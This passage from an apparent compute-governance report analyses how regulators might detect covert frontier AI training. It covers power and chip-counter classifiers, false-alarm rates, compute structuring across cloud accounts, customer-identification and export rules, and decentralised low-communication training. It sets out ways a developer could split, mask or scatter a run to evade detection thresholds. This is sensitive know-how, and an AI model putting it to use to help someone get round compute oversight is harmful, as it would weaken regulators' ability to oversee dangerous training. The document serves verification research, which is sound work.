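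Some signals that resemble training should become relatively weaker at this scale. On a single A100, the card's power controller produces its own cycle about every two to three seconds whenever the load varies. Controllers on separate cards aren't synchronised, so their combined swing should grow only with the square root of the number of cards, while the swing from synchronised training grows in proportion to the number of cards. With 10,000 cards, the controllers' swing would be about 100 times as large as on one card, and the training swing 10,000 times as large. Kimpson and colleagues expect this from theory but haven't measured it.

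The building's total energy use is a much weaker signal than the cycle. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had done before. With meter error included, the uncertainty was 41 watts per card. If 100,000 cards all shifted together, that would be 4.1 megawatts, about what 11,000 fully busy cards draw. This is only a rough scaling from one card. A real building also has power supply losses and a cooling system that draws power, and the operator decides how to spread the declared work over the chips. Kimpson and colleagues call a precise limit for many chips an open question.

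### How often a flag is right

In the earlier example of 1,010 jobs, about one flag in seven was right. More generally, if b is the share of observed windows that contain training, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Rahman and Tajdari's chip-counter classifier had a detection rate of 98.9 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent per half-minute window. Those rates give the following results for 100,000 windows.

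| Windows that contain training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,890 | 2,754 | About four in five |
| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | About one in four |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,057 | About one in 32 |

The same classifier could be quite reliable at an AI laboratory that trains models all day and nearly useless at a general cloud company. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of training, which is 1 per cent in the second row and 0.1 per cent in the third. A better detection rate would hardly help, since the classifier already detects almost all the training.

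The 3.06 per cent rate may not hold outside the laboratory, because it depends on the mixture of work that Rahman and Tajdari chose to record. A machine with a different mixture would have a higher or lower rate.

The number of false alarms grows with the number of GPUs monitored. If the classifier checked 100,000 GPUs every 30 seconds and all of them were doing innocent work, it would raise 3,060 false flags in each round of checks, or about 367,000 an hour. Kimpson's monitor, which flags anything that differs from the declared work, did better, with one alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would still produce about 11,400 alarms an hour.

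That second figure is based on a single alarm in 8.8 hours. If alarms come at random and at a constant rate, that is compatible with anything from about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour for the whole fleet. Kimpson's GPU was also idle for most of the test. But even 290 an hour is nearly 7,000 a day, far too many for inspectors to follow up one by one.

### Combining readings over a whole job

A large training run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can wait until many readings agree before acting. Suppose the verifier checks ten half-minute windows from each GPU and raises an alarm only if the classifier flags at least six of them. If the classifier's errors were independent, a GPU that wasn't training would set off this alarm about once in 6.5 million checks. The fleet of 100,000 GPUs would then produce one false alarm roughly every five hours, instead of 367,000 flags an hour. The verifier would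 still almost always catch a GPU that was training.

Kimpson and colleagues used a more flexible method for their simulated facility, which allows the verifier to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The detector gives every five-minute window a score. The verifier compares it with the scores of 5,000 windows known to contain no large training run and works out p, roughly the share of them that scored at least as high. A running total, which starts at 1, is then multiplied by

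1 ÷ (2 × √p).

A typical innocent window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the total by about 0.7. A window that only 1 per cent of innocent windows would match multiplies it by 5. The multiplier averages 1 over many innocent windows. If the windows are independent, the chance that an innocent facility's total ever reaches 1,000 is therefore at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm to go off at a total of 1,000, and it did so in 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

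At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window, a building produces nearly three false alarms a day. At the improved rate of 3 in 2,000 days, it produces one about every 22 months. A hundred such buildings would produce about one a week, so inspectors could look into every one.

Both calculations assume that errors occur at random. A false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent could mean that the classifier occasionally misreads each job that should not be flagged, or that it always misreads about 3 per cent of these jobs and never misreads the rest. Combining readings removes nearly all the errors in the first case but none in the second. With 100,000 GPUs, the second case would leave about 3,060 of them flagged continuously.

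Kimpson's tests suggest the second case is realistic. One version of a laboratory classifier labelled every window of prompt reading on his GPU as training. The DeepSeek service described earlier used 32 GPUs to read prompts for every 144 that wrote answers. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs with the same proportions, about 18,000 would read prompts, and such a classifier would flag all of them permanently. Checking more chips wouldn't help, because they all run the same program and the classifier would make the same mistake on each.

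Combining readings can make a mistake of this kind look more convincing. If an innocent service always produced windows with p = 0.01, the facility detector's total would pass 1,000 after five windows. If each window scored higher than all 5,000 comparison windows, two would be enough, and the alarm would go off after ten minutes.

One advantage of repeated mistakes is that many alarms share a single cause. If 18,000 GPUs are flagged because they are all processing prompts, one inquiry can explain every alarm. The verifier could then add prompt processing to a list of known exceptions. Kimpson and colleagues compare this to the search for gravitational waves, where physicists keep catalogues of the false signals that their instruments produce. Physicists don't have to guard against deliberate deception, but an operator who knew the verifier's list could try to make training resemble something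 on it.

The alternative is to adjust the alarm to each facility using its own records instead of a simulation. That would account for services that run there every day, but the records have the same weaknesses as Kimpson's reference recordings. They may contain hidden training, and they go out of date, since a new service may run on thousands of chips from its first day.

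## Piecing together a run split among accounts and providers

The detectors described so far examine one chip, one rack or one building. A developer could split a large run among accounts or cloud companies so that no part looks large enough to matter. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, after a practice in finance. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so a customer who wants to avoid the report may split $27,000 into three deposits of $9,000.

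Unlike separate deposits, the parts of a training run must be combined into one model, which helps the verifier. Someone has to transfer partly trained weights from one job to the next or keep several copies of the model in sync, and both leave traces in network traffic.

Seferis and Fist argue that detection is probably feasible, but they don't test this with an experiment or simulation. Most of their assumptions about cloud companies come from *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist co-wrote.

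### Three classes and five assumptions

Seferis and Fist sort compute structuring into three classes:

- **Jobs in sequence.** Each job stays below the reporting threshold and continues from the weights that the previous one produced, perhaps under another account. They consider this the most straightforward and economical class, because the engineering hardly changes.
- **Jobs in parallel.** Several accounts or providers each train a copy of the model and exchange updates from time to time. This depends on low-communication training, which researchers had tried only on small models when the paper was written.
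- **Masking.** The developer makes training look like other work, such as serving a model or simulating the weather.

Their method for detecting all three assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, and that those providers can record each job's hardware, duration, operations and traffic without seeing code or data. It also assumes that the providers know who their customers are and report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator, possibly identifying customers by number instead of legal name.

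Seferis and Fist's last assumption is that a developer will accept a training run of 18 months at most. Frontier runs typically take about 100 days. They want to make secret training take three years or more, though they don't claim to make it impossible. By the end of those three years, the frontier will have moved on and regulators will have had time to react.

The assumption about the number of providers is weaker for a divided run, because it counts companies that can host a whole frontier run, and there must be more that can host part of one. Some developers own their chips, so they have no outside provider to report them. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that large technology companies could keep the same records on their internal computing, but leaves the details to further research.

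### One test for jobs, another for customers

Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms. One, called the job test here, labels a single job. If the customer declares that the job is training, the label is "training". Otherwise the provider compares the job's total operations, average operations per second and bandwidth between nodes with the thresholds C, R and B respectively.

| Thresholds the job reaches | Label |
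|---|---|
| All three | Training |
| One or two | Potentially training |
| None | Non-training |

The test uses the theoretical operation count, so a provider can label a job before it starts. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24, because a hundred jobs of that size could add up to a reportable run.

The other algorithm, the customer test, adds up the operations of one customer's jobs that could be training. It sums jobs that run one after another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, D, and combinations of the two. It marks the customer for inspection if any sum reaches the legal threshold for total operations or any combined rate reaches R.

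Suppose a customer runs 25 jobs one after another, each using 4 × 10^24 operations. Each job is far below 10^26, but their total reaches it, so the provider marks the customer for inspection. The test doesn't depend on whether the jobs are related, so 25 unrelated experiments would give the same result.

The algorithm takes running and planned jobs as its input, but it can add up a sequence of jobs only if the provider also keeps finished jobs on the list, perhaps for years. It also examines every subset of jobs, and 40 jobs have more than a trillion subsets. For jobs in sequence, a standard scheduling method would find the largest total much faster.

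Seferis and Fist suggest setting D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of weight updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. They don't give a figure. The gradients of the 671-billion-weight model come to 1.342 terabytes, so 350,000 updates, as in the Llama 1 example, would give about 470,000 terabytes. Dividing that by a thousand would set D at about 470 terabytes. Two jobs that synchronised only once every 500 steps would still exchange about 940 terabytes, which exceeds D, so the test would add them together.

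Jobs that aren't part of a split training run can also exceed this limit. At the 3.7 gigabytes per second estimated earlier, a server that reads prompts for other servers to answer would pass 470 terabytes in about a day and a half. The test would then treat the jobs that read prompts and the jobs that answer them as possible parts of one training run.

### How low the rate threshold has to be

Seferis and Fist want R to be so low that nobody can train a frontier model below it in less than three or four years. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations and a period of three years, that gives

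R = 10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second.

About 1,070 H100s reach that threshold at their 16-bit peak. The number depends on the legal total and the delay the regulator wants to impose.

| Legal total | Shortest time allowed | R, operations per second | H100s at 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 months | 2.1 × 10^18 | 2,140 |
| 10^26 | 3 years | 1.06 × 10^18 | 1,070 |
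| 10^26 | 4 years | 7.9 × 10^17 | 800 |
| 10^25 | 3 years | 1.06 × 10^17 | 107 |

In the customer test, checking total operations adds little to the rate threshold. Anyone who performs 10^26 operations within three years must average at least R, so the total adds only customers who take longer than that. Checking the rate also requires no record of past usage. A run on 16,000 H100s operates at about fifteen times R from its first day, whether one account pays for the whole run or a new account takes over every week. This is why Seferis and Fist claim that dividing a run into consecutive jobs makes no difference to detection, and they are right about the arithmetic.

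But the same threshold also catches much ordinary work. A customer who rents 1,100 H100s for one hour would be flagged for inspection, even though those chips can perform at most 3.9 × 10^21 operations in that time, less than 1/25,000 of 10^26.

Serving fleets cause a more lasting problem. Seven sets of the DeepSeek service's reading and writing units would contain 1,232 GPUs. If each GPU matched an H100, the fleet would exceed R for as long as the service ran and pass 10^24 theoretical operations in under ten days. It could also exceed the bandwidth threshold, because each set divides the model among servers connected by fast links. If it did, the job test would wrongly classify the service as training.

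A declaration doesn't help an honest operator much. The algorithm immediately labels a customer who declares training as training, but it has no step that accepts a declaration of inference.

Seferis and Fist deliberately accept false alarms because they would rather investigate an innocent customer than miss a dangerous training run. They expect the burden to be modest because few companies can finance frontier training. But a limit of 1,070 H100s, one-fifteenth of the Llama cluster, would also cover many customers who couldn't pay for a frontier run. If a regulator based R on the EU's 10^25 FLOP, the limit would fall to 107 H100s, or 14 eight-GPU servers.

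The regulator could exempt more customers by assuming realistic utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,070 H100s would take about seven and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, and finishing in three years would take about 2,670. Raising the limit to 2,670 would exempt every fleet between the two sizes, but it would leave less margin against a developer who used the chips more efficiently or trained with 8-bit numbers.

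Better training methods lower the limit further. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24, and the matching rate threshold would be about 40 H100s. Seferis and Fist recommend reviewing the thresholds regularly, but each reduction would also catch more innocent customers. If the thresholds stayed the same, a developer willing to wait three years could build the equivalent of today's frontier model without reaching R. That matters more if the regulator is worried about a fixed level of ability than if it is worried about whichever model is most advanced.

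### What masking can and can't change

Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can mask a training job only by running extra work beside it. The developer can't remove the operations, speed or bandwidth that training needs, so a job that exceeds the thresholds will still exceed them when masked.

The argument is sound for total operations, because training a given model on given data takes roughly the same number of operations however the run is disguised, and added work only raises the count. It is less certain for speed, because a developer willing to wait can train more slowly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that low-communication training can greatly reduce bandwidth. Seferis and Fist classify such methods under parallel jobs rather than masking, but a provider who compares bandwidth with a threshold sees the lower figure either way.

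They offer two more ways to detect parallel jobs that exchange little data. An ordinary training run exchanges almost no data with the outside world, so any job that looks like training and does exchange data deserves attention. The exchanges would also come at regular intervals, which makes a recognisable pattern. They concede only that detection would fail for a run whose parts train with almost no data passing between them and combine at the end. They add that detection would be even harder if a developer could use a hundred small parts instead of ten larger ones, partly because their customer test leaves out jobs that the job test has labelled "non-training".

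Even where the thresholds hold, the inspector still has to find out what the flagged customers are running. Suppose a provider flags 200 customers and all of them say they are serving chatbots. The totals can't show whether that is true, so the inspector needs power readings or chip counters. Adding other activity can disguise training from these measurements, as laboratory tests showed when low-rank adaptation was diluted with inference.

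Masking therefore can't keep a large run out of the group of suspects, but it may help the developer get cleared. Inspectors face more pressure to clear cases quickly when the group contains more innocent customers.

The operation thresholds also miss some risks. Seferis and Fist note that anyone with the weights of an openly released model can cheaply remove its safety training. Doing so takes far too little computing for either algorithm to detect.

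### Whose jobs to add together

The customer test adds up only the jobs of one identified customer. It works less well if a developer appears under several names, and how much less depends on how the run is split.

When a run is split into jobs that follow one another at full speed, each job still exceeds the rate threshold R, so the provider flags every account separately. The inspector sees several medium-sized jobs and may not realise that they form one run, but has a reason to ask. When the jobs run side by side, the accounts divide the rate between them, and with enough accounts none reaches R. Detecting the run then requires linking the account holders' identities. It also requires linking traffic records across providers, because a provider can measure how much data leaves its datacentre but may not know whose job received it at another company.

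Seferis and Fist treat identification as largely solved, since cloud providers already collect names, addresses, card details and IP addresses. Heim and colleagues were more cautious, warning that customers can falsify much of this data and that identifying a well-funded customer who wants to hide may require the methods banks use for high-risk clients. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports to find a company's beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately controls it. Heim and colleagues thought such checks practical because few customers need enough hardware for a frontier model. The low rate threshold also undermines that argument, because checks suited to a few dozen customers might have to cover thousands.

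### Customer identification in 2026

Seferis and Fist write that cloud providers already have to verify their customers' identities, but the broadest US rule on this has remained a proposal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, set it out in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. According to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024), companies would have had to record each customer's name, address, source of payment, email, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to take responsibility for their foreign resellers and report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model.

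In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the know-your-customer rule as not enacted. Even if enacted, the rule would not have covered American customers.

A narrower rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a datacentre they know will give companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule responds to a gap described in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026): Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips could apparently rent them in datacentres in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries.

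The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion to about 750 H100s, a somewhat stricter limit than the 1,070 in the rate example. At full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations.

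Several features of the rule are similar to those required for the customer test. The rule adds up capacity across linked datacentres, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as one system. It also traces a customer's ownership to the ultimate parent company and covers access through intermediaries. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters must obtain the datacentre's records of its customer checks. If the datacentre refuses, the government presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first.

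The rule limits peak capacity for training and inference alike, with an exception for systems that only recommend products or content. Regulators therefore don't have to work out what the chips are doing, except to check that a recommender system really is one. But they can't use the rule to identify a training run, and it doesn't cover an American or European developer that splits a run for its own use among several accounts.

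Operators may find it difficult to comply even for the customers the rule does cover. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that they may need to know their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them a right to this information. The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. With the new rule, the bureau appears to claim those powers under existing law.

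### Sharing reports

Heim and colleagues found that providers exchange customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and assess credit risk, and hand over records when a government lawfully demands them. Sharing reports on large AI jobs would extend this practice. Seferis and Fist describe such sharing as "only partially implemented", but don't name a provider that does it.

The November rule requires some reports to the government about customers and hardware. Anyone who relies on the exception for recommender systems must report the company served, the capacity provided and the checks performed. Suppliers must also file monthly reports on certain shipments to American-owned recipients in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. None of these reports lists the operations, duration and traffic of individual jobs, which the customer test adds up. Datacentres pass information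 about customers to their chip suppliers, but detecting a divided run would require competing datacentres to compare their records. Malaysia's trade minister has said that datacentres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. That would help with an inventory but not with linking accounts.

Seferis and Fist consider the remaining obstacle political because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure and an international body to run it. They suggest that providers could start voluntarily. Heim and colleagues warn that developers may move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments take part.

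Seferis and Fist propose replacing names with customer numbers, which would protect privacy. But two providers can match their records only if both give the same developer the same number. The hardest part must therefore come first: establishing who owns each account, including accounts that companies in different countries hold for the same owner.

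## The record of training over distant sites and slow links

A developer who splits a training run among distant datacentres has to synchronise the copies of the model over long-distance links. The public internet is too slow for this with ordinary training methods. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion weights whose copies exchange gradients over home connections at 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run would need about 235,000 of them, so it would last about 5,000 years. Low-communication training methods make the exchanges less frequent and smaller, and developers have now used them on models with tens of billions of weights.

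### How copies train apart

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, trains a model in rounds. Every group of chips starts a round with the same weights and trains its own copy on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. At the end of the round, each group calculates how much its weights have changed. The groups average these changes and use the average to update the shared weights for the next round.

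In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained models of 60 to 400 million weights on eight groups of machines that exchanged results every 500 steps. Their main model, with 150 million weights, reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better text prediction). Ordinary training with the same amount of computing reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an independent replication at the same size, found almost no difference between the two methods (13.73 and 13.68), and also ran the DiLoCo method across three countries.

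In the 2023 results, going from 8 groups to 64 used eight times as much computing but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Copies of a model diverge when they train separately, and averaging many of them loses part of what each has learned.

### Why developers spread a run

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two groups of users: very large companies that train across several of their own datacentres, and communities that pool hardware over the internet. The communities want to train models that none of their members could afford alone. The companies are mainly short of electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that five gigawatts is hard to find in one place in the United States, and easier to find across several counties or states.

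A company that can lay its own cables doesn't need low-communication training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a run of 5 × 10^28 operations on 10 gigawatts, split among 23 American sites near gas power plants with spare capacity. The sites would exchange full gradients at each step, about every five seconds, over 4,800 kilometres of new optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the datacentres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get the power, because a network of sites means more permits, more points of failure and more engineering.

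Frontier developers have taken steps towards training across distant sites. According to the same article, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring datacentre buildings, NVIDIA tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two datacentres 1,000 kilometres apart, and Microsoft plans to link large AI datacentres in different regions for training.

Google has other reasons to work on slow links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version in which each group of chips keeps running when another fails, and old and new chips can work on the same model. That would let the company use idle chips wherever they are.

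### The runs so far

Spreading a run across distant sites can waste computing in two ways. Chips may stand idle while the sites exchange data, and each operation may improve the model less because the sites' copies of it drift apart. Developers usually report the idle time, which is easy to measure. Measuring the second loss requires comparing the model with one trained in the ordinary way.

The table draws on the developers' own reports where possible. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement of DiLoCo. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) covers the best-known run by the start-up Prime Intellect, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) covers a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. The details of DiLoCoX come from the newsletter Import AI (2025). The operation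 counts for DiLoCo and the lower figure for Consilience, a model by Nous Research, are calculated with the formula 6 × P × D.

| Run | Weights | Chips and sites | Links between sites | Total operations | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 60–400 million | 8 groups | – | About 2.5 × 10^20 (150-million model) | None in quality |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 nodes, three continents | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 4–17% idle time |
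| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | Up to 4 billion | 2 groups | 1–5 Gbit/s (simulated) | Up to 2 × 10^21 | About 5% idle time (simulated), little or none in quality |
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | 107 billion | – | 1 Gbit/s | – | "Negligible" |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | – | Internet | 3–6 × 10^23 | – |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at once, at least 8 B200s each | 0.5 Gbit/s down, 0.11 up | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5% idle time |
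| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | – | 0.3 points of accuracy in a related test |
| NVIDIA's test, 2025 | 340 billion | Two datacentres, 1,000 km apart | – | – | – |
| *For comparison:* Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16,000 H100s | Datacentre network | 3.8 × 10^25 | – |
| *For comparison:* Grok 4 | – | – | – | About 5 × 10^26 | – |

Idle time is no longer a serious obstacle at this scale. Covenant's participants alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of exchanging results. While training, the chips also run at about the same share of their peak capacity as in a datacentre. INTELLECT-1 used 36 to 41 per cent, and *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.

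The models' quality is harder to judge. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023 that had trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against Llama's 65.6 per cent, but it scored lower on some other tests. The two models also differed in their data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow links. In the same tests, Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about what guessing would give on four-choice questions.

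Which public run is the largest depends on the measure. Lidin and colleagues claim that Covenant is the largest run spread around the world, in both model size and computing. DiLoCoX had more weights, though a model's size doesn't show how long it trained, and Epoch AI had already estimated that earlier public runs used up to 6 × 10^23 operations. These differences are small compared with the gap to frontier runs. Covenant used about 5 × 10^23 operations, which is roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25, an eightieth of what Llama 3.1 405B used, and a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. Frontier runs have probably grown since.

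Those totals cover pre-training. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites, because a slightly outdated copy of the model can generate the attempts that the current model learns from. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes helped improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the weights, and a classifier monitoring one of the generating nodes would have detected inference.

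### How far can it grow?

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, because someone would have to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth won't stop decentralised runs from reaching today's frontier scale, but that internet projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

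The estimate includes a penalty for adding nodes, based on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Going from one node to eight cost as much as losing a third of the computing, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run on N nodes needs

extra computing factor ≈ 1.5^(log N ÷ log 8).

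The factor is about 6 for 10,000 nodes, but this is a guess from small experiments, because nobody has trained a large model on close to that many.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), of MIRI, uses simulations to test whether regulators can safely ignore small groups of chips because they have only internet-grade links. Epoch AI considered volunteers and small companies, whereas Rahman assumes a rich developer who buys hardware to escape regulation. He limits each node to the computing power of 16 H100s, the level above which a MIRI proposal for an international agreement would require registration. The nodes communicate at 100 megabits per second, and the developer has two years to train.

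| Useful operations | Nodes | Accelerators | Hardware cost | Operations actually performed | Quality matches an efficient central run of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | About 75,300 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first column accounts for the losses from distributing the training run. The European and Californian laws count operations performed, so the second and third rows are well past their thresholds. The last column also accounts for each node's limited memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more text than is efficient. At the top of the range, $3.8 billion buys a model about as good as GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train.

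The two-year limit matters a great deal. It comes from an argument that a run shouldn't last so long that a later one, with better chips and methods and more money, would overtake it:

longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending).

At today's growth rates, the answer is about four and a half months. Rahman's figure of two years assumes that a treaty has severely slowed progress. He argues that six months would still be enough to pass the thresholds, but by simple proportion the 34 nodes would perform only about 6.7 × 10^24 operations in that time, which is below the EU's threshold. Without a treaty, the same result would take several times as many chips.

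Other assumptions also favour the developer. Rahman assumes that there is enough good text for the largest runs and that no node delays the others. He calibrated the losses on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Under less favourable assumptions about one of the methods, the quality-adjusted total at 2,000 nodes falls by about half. But Covenant compressed its exchanges far more than the first version of his simulator allowed, with little apparent harm. He considers the general finding robust and the exact figures above 10^26 very uncertain.

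Rahman is more pessimistic than Epoch AI about efficiency, but also more worried about the outcome because he assumes that somebody is willing to pay for the extra compute. For 34 nodes, the formula above gives a factor of 2, while his simulation gives 2.7 with the effects of compression included. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* leans towards his view, and warns that if these methods keep scaling, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training physically. The record so far can't settle this, since even the highest estimate for a public run over internet links, 6 × 10^23 operations, is about a seventeenth of the European threshold.

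### Would a traffic limit still notice?

Rare exchanges can still add up to a lot of data. Take the model with 671 billion weights from the earlier calculation, whose gradients come to 1.342 terabytes. If each node holds one copy and synchronises every 500 steps, and each step takes 10 seconds, then

average traffic = 2 × 1.342 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 5,000 seconds ≈ 5.4 × 10^8 bytes per second.

That averages about 0.5 GB/s, some 500 times the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed after their two-node test. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in parts instead of all at once, which lowered the peak rate eightfold in one test but would leave the average unchanged, so a meter that adds up traffic over hours would still count every part.

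The 500-fold margin varies with how a run is set up. Synchronising every 100 steps, as INTELLECT-1 did, or every 30, as Covenant did, would raise it. Compression lowers it, and Covenant compressed its exchanges to less than a hundredth of their original size. The margin also changes with model size, step length and how the work is divided. A regulator therefore can't calculate it once and rely on the result for years.

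Rahman's results suggest that training under a strict limit would still be expensive. When he reduced the links from 100 to 10 megabits per second, the hardware cost of reaching 10^25 useful operations rose from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Ten megabits per second is 1.25 MB/s, close to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit. He nevertheless rejects bandwidth caps because he is considering the public internet, where a developer can buy a faster connection and a low cap would hurt every household. Neither objection applies to a cap inside a datacentre that inspectors already know about, though such a cap wouldn't affect chips they haven't found.

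### What distance hides and what it leaves

A training run spread over distant sites can fall outside definitions that require one building or fast links. The revoked American order required both in its definition of a large cluster. It would not have counted Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network as a single cluster, though each large site might have qualified separately. The Commerce Department's later proposal allowed for several sites and would probably have covered that network, but not nodes on ordinary internet connections.

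Power use at each site also becomes less informative, by an amount that depends on the site's size. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan draws 300 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A node with 16 H100s is small enough for an ordinary commercial building, and Rahman expects that inspectors couldn't find such nodes by their heat or electricity use.

Spreading a run over distant sites doesn't reduce the total number of operations, and slow links increase it. Rahman's 10^25 case takes 2.7 times as many operations as an efficient central run. The number of chips can grow much more, because slow links leave them idle. A single site could perform 10^26 operations in two years with about 2,000 H100s, at 40 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers. The simulated network needs about 75,300, nearly 40 times as many. A developer who spreads a very large run is therefore harder to detect at any one site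 but easier to detect in records of chip purchases. The 10^25 case is harder to find in those records because it needs only 544 chips.

### Counting by owner, and other replies

Regulators could respond by adding up all of one owner's chips, regardless of where they are or how they are connected. Rahman recommends a registry that records who has each chip, every transfer and every chip taken out of use. He would combine it with chips that can prove their location, because if many of them stopped reporting, that would itself be a warning. But existing chips can't prove their location without suitable firmware, and smuggled ones wouldn't be in the registry. An owner might also hold chips through several companies, which raises the same problem as linking cloud accounts.

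Counting chips by owner doesn't work when a run's chips belong to many owners. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant, and INTELLECT-1 drew on 30 independent providers. None of them needed a large fleet. A regulator would instead have to add up the chips used in each run, starting with its coordinator. That is hard unless the organisers recruit in public and publish the result, as these did.

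Rahman rates six possible replies. The ratings are his judgements and not measurements.

| Reply | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Registration of nodes with large memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
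| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Whistleblowers matter more for a scattered run because hundreds of sites need many more people to install and repair the hardware than one datacentre does. Scattering also helps inspectors, since evidence at one node may lead to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that such measures together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a run secret. Rahman is less confident about states in his own table, and he writes that no single measure would defeat a determined state. MIRI's conclusion also depends on an international agreement that lets inspectors visit suspicious sites, and no such agreement exists.

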